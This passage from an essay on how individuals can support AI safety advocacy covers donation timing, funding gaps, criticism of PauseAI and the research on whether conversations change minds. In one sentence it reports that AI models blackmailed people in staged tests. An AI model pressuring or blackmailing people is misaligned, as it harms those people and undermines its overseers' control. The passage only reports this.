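Hardly any of this money has reached the field yet. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Charities for global health and animal welfare are hoping for the money too, and some employees will put their shares in donor-advised funds, which can hold charitable money for years before paying it out. Political groups have already received money, though. Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and Hashim and Irwin say that staff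 at both Anthropic and OpenAI have given to groups opposing Leading the Future.

Because of the delay, a small gift may be more useful now than later. $100 may do more for a group this winter than next summer, when the group could have a rich donor, because a group that closes in February can't benefit from a donor who arrives in May.

A donor might also worry about how much of the field's money depends on AI companies' share prices. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter cites Claude's estimate of 10% but thinks it is too low. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, whose money supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are also heavily exposed. Donations from a nurse's salary would hold up better in such a crash, and they come from someone with no stake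 in the companies under scrutiny. However, it would take a great many donations of that size to replace one $36 million grant.

### Are the campaign groups short of money?

Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that groups which organise ordinary people have been "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field, and that money would help them within weeks rather than months. The post, published on November 25, is mostly a roundup of such groups. Most of them wrote their own entries, and nobody has independently verified the claims. One of the groups, Humans in Control, is raising money, and *Announcing Humans in Control* records that Gates founded it in January 2026 and handed over to a new director in August.

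Other signs suggest the claim is at least partly right. A commenter on PauseAI's appeal for funds, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, asked whether local volunteers knew that the organisation had money only until October. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, ran out of money in 2025, a year after one careful donor listed it among his top choices. A defender of the group blamed both its hiring mistakes and funders who held advocacy to a higher standard than research.

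A group that is short of money isn't necessarily a good place to donate, since a foundation may have turned it down after finding its work unimpressive. The case for giving is stronger when foundations decline for reasons unrelated to quality, and here the reasons seem to be mixed. American private foundations aren't allowed to earmark grants for lobbying. Coefficient Giving has more freedom but worries about its reputation, especially when a group attacks particular companies. Yet PauseAI's American branch and MIRI are ordinary charities that foundations could easily support, and many still don't.

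### Research or advocacy

Donors who favour advocacy argue that research on making AI safe is useful only if companies apply it, and that without a law companies can ignore it whenever it slows them down. They also point out that the AI industry spent more than $100 million on lobbying the US government in 2025, while the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which one donor believed was the biggest spender on the safety side, spent $310,000. The same donor counted only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient Giving's AI programme made that year, but a commenter named five more of over $1 million each. All five went to charities, though, which are allowed to do only limited lobbying.

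Since then the gap in election spending has narrowed. By mid-October Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million in total, less than Anthropic alone has given Public First Action. Hashim and Irwin judge that the safety side is now the one willing to outspend its opponents. "Advocacy" is therefore too broad a category to call neglected, since television advertising for congressional candidates has rich backers while a volunteer group in a small city probably has none.

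AISafety.info still describes research as short of money, but its claim is dated late 2024, before several of the grants above were made. Grantmakers now reportedly struggle to spend the money they have. This weakens the case for adding $100 to a large laboratory's budget, but leaves the case for funding small, unusual research projects largely unchanged.

Research has one clear advantage for donors because its results are usually public. Much lobbying happens in private, and a group may have good reasons not to describe it, so a small donor to advocacy mostly has to rely on trust. ControlAI publishes more than most groups, including its count of British signatories, but it isn't seeking $100 donations.

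Tax deductions make less difference than donors tend to think. Gifts to American charities are usually deductible, unlike gifts to lobbying groups or candidates. For someone who pays tax at 22%, deducting $100 saves at most $22. Lobbying therefore has to do about 1.3 times as much good per dollar to make up for the lost deduction, and no one can estimate the value of either gift that precisely.

### The charge that PauseAI does harm

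Some people in the field think that giving to PauseAI is worse than giving nothing. The most detailed accusation came in late 2024 from the head of a small fund that tests messages about AI risk, who was also seeking donations. He complained that, according to PauseAI's website, criminals would more likely than not use AI to hack everything and bring down society. He said that anyone who knows about computer security would dismiss that claim, and then the warning about extinction too. PauseAI's leaders corrected the page after he spoke to them.

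He was harsher about the separate American branch, PauseAI US, which in February 2024 protested against OpenAI "working with the Pentagon". By his account, the work consisted of open-source cybersecurity tools and talks about preventing suicide among veterans. Most of the protesters had come because of extinction risk, and those he spoke to felt deceived when they learned the details. He advised donors ideally to give to neither organisation, but to prefer the global one to PauseAI US.

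The donor the critic was addressing had read the dispute and thought it mattered less than the critic did. He said PauseAI US was less competent than an ideal protest group but more competent than most real ones. Another supporter argued that when the danger is near and so few people are campaigning, a group has to do a lot of damage before the world would be better off without it. The critic replied that he wasn't against campaigning, but wanted campaigners to be honest because manipulation tends to come out and discredit the cause.

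A year later, the same donor planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US. He had since reviewed studies of protests and become fairly confident that peaceful ones help, although the good evidence came from nationwide protests far larger than any PauseAI has organised. He also valued the group's letter-writing campaigns, partly because of his own cost model for messages to Congress.

Neither side has measured the harm or the benefit. The critic's examples are specific and the damage he fears is plausible, but he doesn't identify any legislator or expert who turned against AI safety because of PauseAI. Two errors by a young organisation, one of which it corrected, are weak evidence that it is harmful overall. But they are a good reason to read a group's current leaflets before sending it $100, and to check which PauseAI organisation would receive the money.

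## Do conversations about AI risk change minds or lead to action?

Conversations about AI risk are free, and people can have them with anyone, not just legislators. PauseAI, ControlAI and CAIS all want their supporters to have more of them. The effect of a conversation is harder to measure than that of an email or a donation, because any results come later and go unobserved.

### What the guides advise

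ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* and the Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) *How to discuss AI Risks* both recommend first finding out what the other person thinks about AI and starting from there. If a friend is worried about unemployment, CAIS suggests moving from lost jobs to people losing control over their own lives. For someone with no strong view, ControlAI offers comparisons, such as the safety checks on bridges and aeroplanes.

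The speaker then explains the risk without jargon. CAIS prefers "human extinction" to "existential risk", and "keeping AIs under human control" to "alignment". It reduces the argument to two steps: many experts expect AI far smarter than people before long, and there is a good chance that nobody will be able to control it. To keep this from sounding like science fiction, the speaker mentions things that have already happened. CAIS lists deepfake frauds that fooled executives, a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide, and AI models that blackmailed people. The best-known blackmail cases took place in staged tests, and a friend who looks them up may lose trust in a speaker who left that out.

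If a friend is sceptical, ControlAI advises granting that the doubt is reasonable and then citing people who know the technology, including the heads of the AI companies. Citing company heads could backfire, since 74% of Americans had little or no trust in them in a Quinnipiac University Poll from September 2026. Their warnings may carry extra weight because they concern their own products, but may also sound like advertising. Scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, whom ControlAI also quotes, are probably the safer choice.

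Both organisations want the conversation to end with something the listener can do. CAIS suggests writing to a representative, and warns that people who hear only bad news end up hopeless. But some of the good news it offers is out of date, such as its mention of the US AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed in 2025, dropping "safety" from the name.

### How blunt to be

PauseAI tells supporters to be bold in public about the danger and, by default, to save caveats for footnotes or for when someone asks. The Center for AI Safety says to "avoid hyperbole" and admit uncertainty.

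PauseAI and CAIS disagree less than it seems. PauseAI's advice is about public communication and may not apply to private conversations, and someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone can say so bluntly without exaggerating. Their main disagreement is about whether speakers should express doubt. CAIS thinks they should mention experts' uncertainty, which it regards as part of what makes AI dangerous, while PauseAI thinks a speaker who hedges will sound unconcerned.

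Neither organisation cites a test of its advice. *Messages, frames and messengers*, an Effective Altruism Forum proposal for a group to research the question, describes people who try to explain AI to the public as "largely guessing". The careful version seems the better guess for a conversation between friends, because a friend can ask follow-up questions and will remember an exaggeration.

### Most people already agree

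A conversation could change someone's opinion or prompt action from someone who already agrees. The value of each depends on how many people already agree.

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans broadly supported a more cautious approach to AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, as did 57% of people who said they love the technology. A Quinnipiac poll found that 86% favoured independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

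But AI's salience, meaning how prominent the issue is in people's minds, is much lower. When Navigator Research asked people to pick five issues for the president and Congress to focus on, 21% included AI, compared with 61% for inflation and 41% for healthcare. AI's share had still tripled since the previous December. In a second AP-NORC poll in October, 35% named AI among the most important issues for their vote and 85% named the economy, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Senior congressional staff expected even less interest. In April, only 6% of them thought AI or data centres would be among voters' top three issues, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

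If two-thirds of people already want more regulation, persuasion can add at most the remaining third, some of whom will be very hard to persuade. But only about one American in seven contacts their member of Congress in a given year, on any subject. There is much more room to get people who already agree to act than to persuade more people, so it is more important to test whether conversations lead to action than whether they change minds.

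However, the agreement is fairly shallow. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. A friend who wants regulation may be thinking of scams and might not sign a letter about extinction. Some groups also have more people left to persuade. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats call the risks of AI very serious, but only 29% of Republicans do.

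### Conversations on the doorstep

The best evidence that a conversation can change a mind comes from campaigns to reduce prejudice. Broockman and Kalla (2016) studied volunteers and staff of two gay and transgender rights groups who went door to door in Miami. The researchers recruited 1,825 voters for what looked like an unrelated series of surveys, then randomly assigned each to get a visit about either transgender people or recycling. Of those voters, 501 came to the door.

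The conversation took about ten minutes. The canvasser asked for the voter's views, showed a video with arguments on both sides, and asked about a time when others had judged the voter for being different. Then the canvasser invited the voter to compare that experience with a transgender person's. Afterwards, these voters rated their feelings towards transgender people about 10 points warmer on a scale called a "feeling thermometer". Three months later, they were still more accepting than the recycling group. First-time canvassers were effective too.

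The same two researchers later tested which part of the conversation changed attitudes. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. In the first, about unauthorised immigrants, some canvassers only presented arguments, which had no detectable effect. Others also exchanged personal stories with the voter and listened without judging, which shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. Two more experiments, about transgender people, found shifts of 0.08 and, by phone, 0.04.

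These effects are small. If attitudes follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.08 standard deviations would move a person from the middle to about the 53rd percentile. Assuming a typical standard deviation of 25 points on a thermometer, the change would be 2 points. The first trial's results are therefore probably too optimistic.

The finding that arguments alone did nothing casts doubt on much of ControlAI's advice, which consists of comparisons and expert quotations. CAIS's advice that people listen first and explain how they came to worry about AI is closer to what worked. But the canvassers also got voters to tell their own stories, which is harder to do with AI because hardly anyone has a personal story about losing control of a superintelligence, while nearly everyone has felt judged. A story about a scam call or a job might work instead, but it could also leave the friend thinking only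 about scams and jobs.

Other differences make it hard to apply these results to AI. The canvassers had training and a script, and they were strangers to the people they visited. The voters had answered a mailed invitation that went to more than 68,000 people, so they were unusually willing to take part. Attitudes to a group of people may also change differently from beliefs about a technology.

In *Discussing global warming leads to greater acceptance of climate science* (2019), Matthew Goldberg and three colleagues surveyed the same Americans twice. Those who talked more about global warming with friends and family at the first survey were more likely to know by the second that scientists agree on its cause, and people who knew this went on to talk about it more. But the researchers did not assign people at random to talk about global warming, so an interest in the news might explain both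 the talking and the learning.

The evidence on getting people to act is more encouraging. Kalla and Broockman note that good personal conversations reliably get more people to vote, even though they seldom change opinions for long. The Brexit campaign that emailed its supporters also got far more of them to write to their MPs just by asking. A friend who is vaguely worried about AI may respond less, since voting is a familiar duty and those supporters had already joined a campaign, though a request from a friend is harder to ignore than a mass email.

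### Messages about AI itself

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common objection that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms such as bias and misinformation. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read headlines about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none.

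The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about present harms, which worried people more throughout. In the second experiment, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop. Talking about extinction therefore probably doesn't make friends care less about present harms such as deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result doesn't settle whether talk of extinction distracts funders and regulators from those harms.

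Reading headlines alone in a survey is very different from talking to a friend, and the experiments don't show whether the effect lasted. Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people signed a petition, a closer test of action, but their article reports results only for attitudes.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk in March 2026. Soares, who runs MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised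 their estimate, and two lowered it.

This is weak evidence of persuasion. There was no control group, the speaker co-wrote the study, and people who have just heard an hour of warnings may feel they ought to sound worried. Such talks also easily reach people who already agree. In this audience, 93% agreed beforehand that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Friends tend to share opinions too. Talking to like-minded people limits how many minds a person can change, but this matters less when the aim is to get people to act.

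### When talk makes things worse

AISafety.info warns in *How can I work on public AI safety outreach?* that low-quality outreach can do more harm than good, and that some people shouldn't do it. People in the field long avoided publicity for fear of making a bad impression. AISafety.info responds that the public has now heard of the risk, so a clumsy speaker no longer spoils anyone's first impression, although they can still replace a vague idea with a wrong one. The 2026 polls support this response.

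The advice is mainly for people who make videos or podcasts or give talks, and how polished the work needs to be depends on the format. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, releases one only if it is the best on its topic in some respect, but a talk can be much less polished. By the same reasoning, a chat with a colleague needs even less polish, because a bad one puts off only one person. A mistake is more dangerous when thousands of people repeat it, as with the exaggerated claim about hacking that PauseAI once had on its website.

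### From ten conversations to a message

Suppose someone talks to *N* people. A share *a* of them already agree, the conversation persuades a share *q* of the rest, and a share *m* of everyone who then agrees sends one message to a representative that they wouldn't otherwise have sent. The number of extra messages is

*N* × [*a* + (1 − *a*) × *q*] × *m*.

The rates below are invented, except that 3.5% is roughly the share of Brexit campaign supporters who wrote when asked.

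| Already agree | Persuaded, of the rest | Send a message, of those who agree | Messages from ten conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 10% | 0.64 |
| 60% | 20% | 10% | 0.68 |
| 60% | 10% | 20% | 1.28 |
| 60% | 10% | 3.5% | 0.22 |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 0.91 |

In the first row, six of the ten people agree from the start, and the speaker persuades another 0.4 on average. Doubling the number persuaded would add only 0.04 messages, while doubling the share who write would add 0.64. A speaker with limited time should therefore spend less of it on winning the argument and more on making the request easy to act on, for instance by opening the form while the friend is still there, so that the message is sent before the friend's enthusiasm fades.

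At twenty minutes each, ten conversations take over three hours and, in the first row, produce less than one message. A person can send their own message in a few minutes, so starting conversations only to generate messages is an inefficient use of time. It makes more sense if the friends would have been talking anyway. Some friends may also raise the subject with others. If each conversation leads to 0.2 more on average, and those do the same, the total number of conversations is 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times as large.

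Where the friends live also matters, because the first few messages to an office may have the most influence. A cousin in a district whose representative has heard nothing about AI may be a better person to ask than a tenth neighbour.
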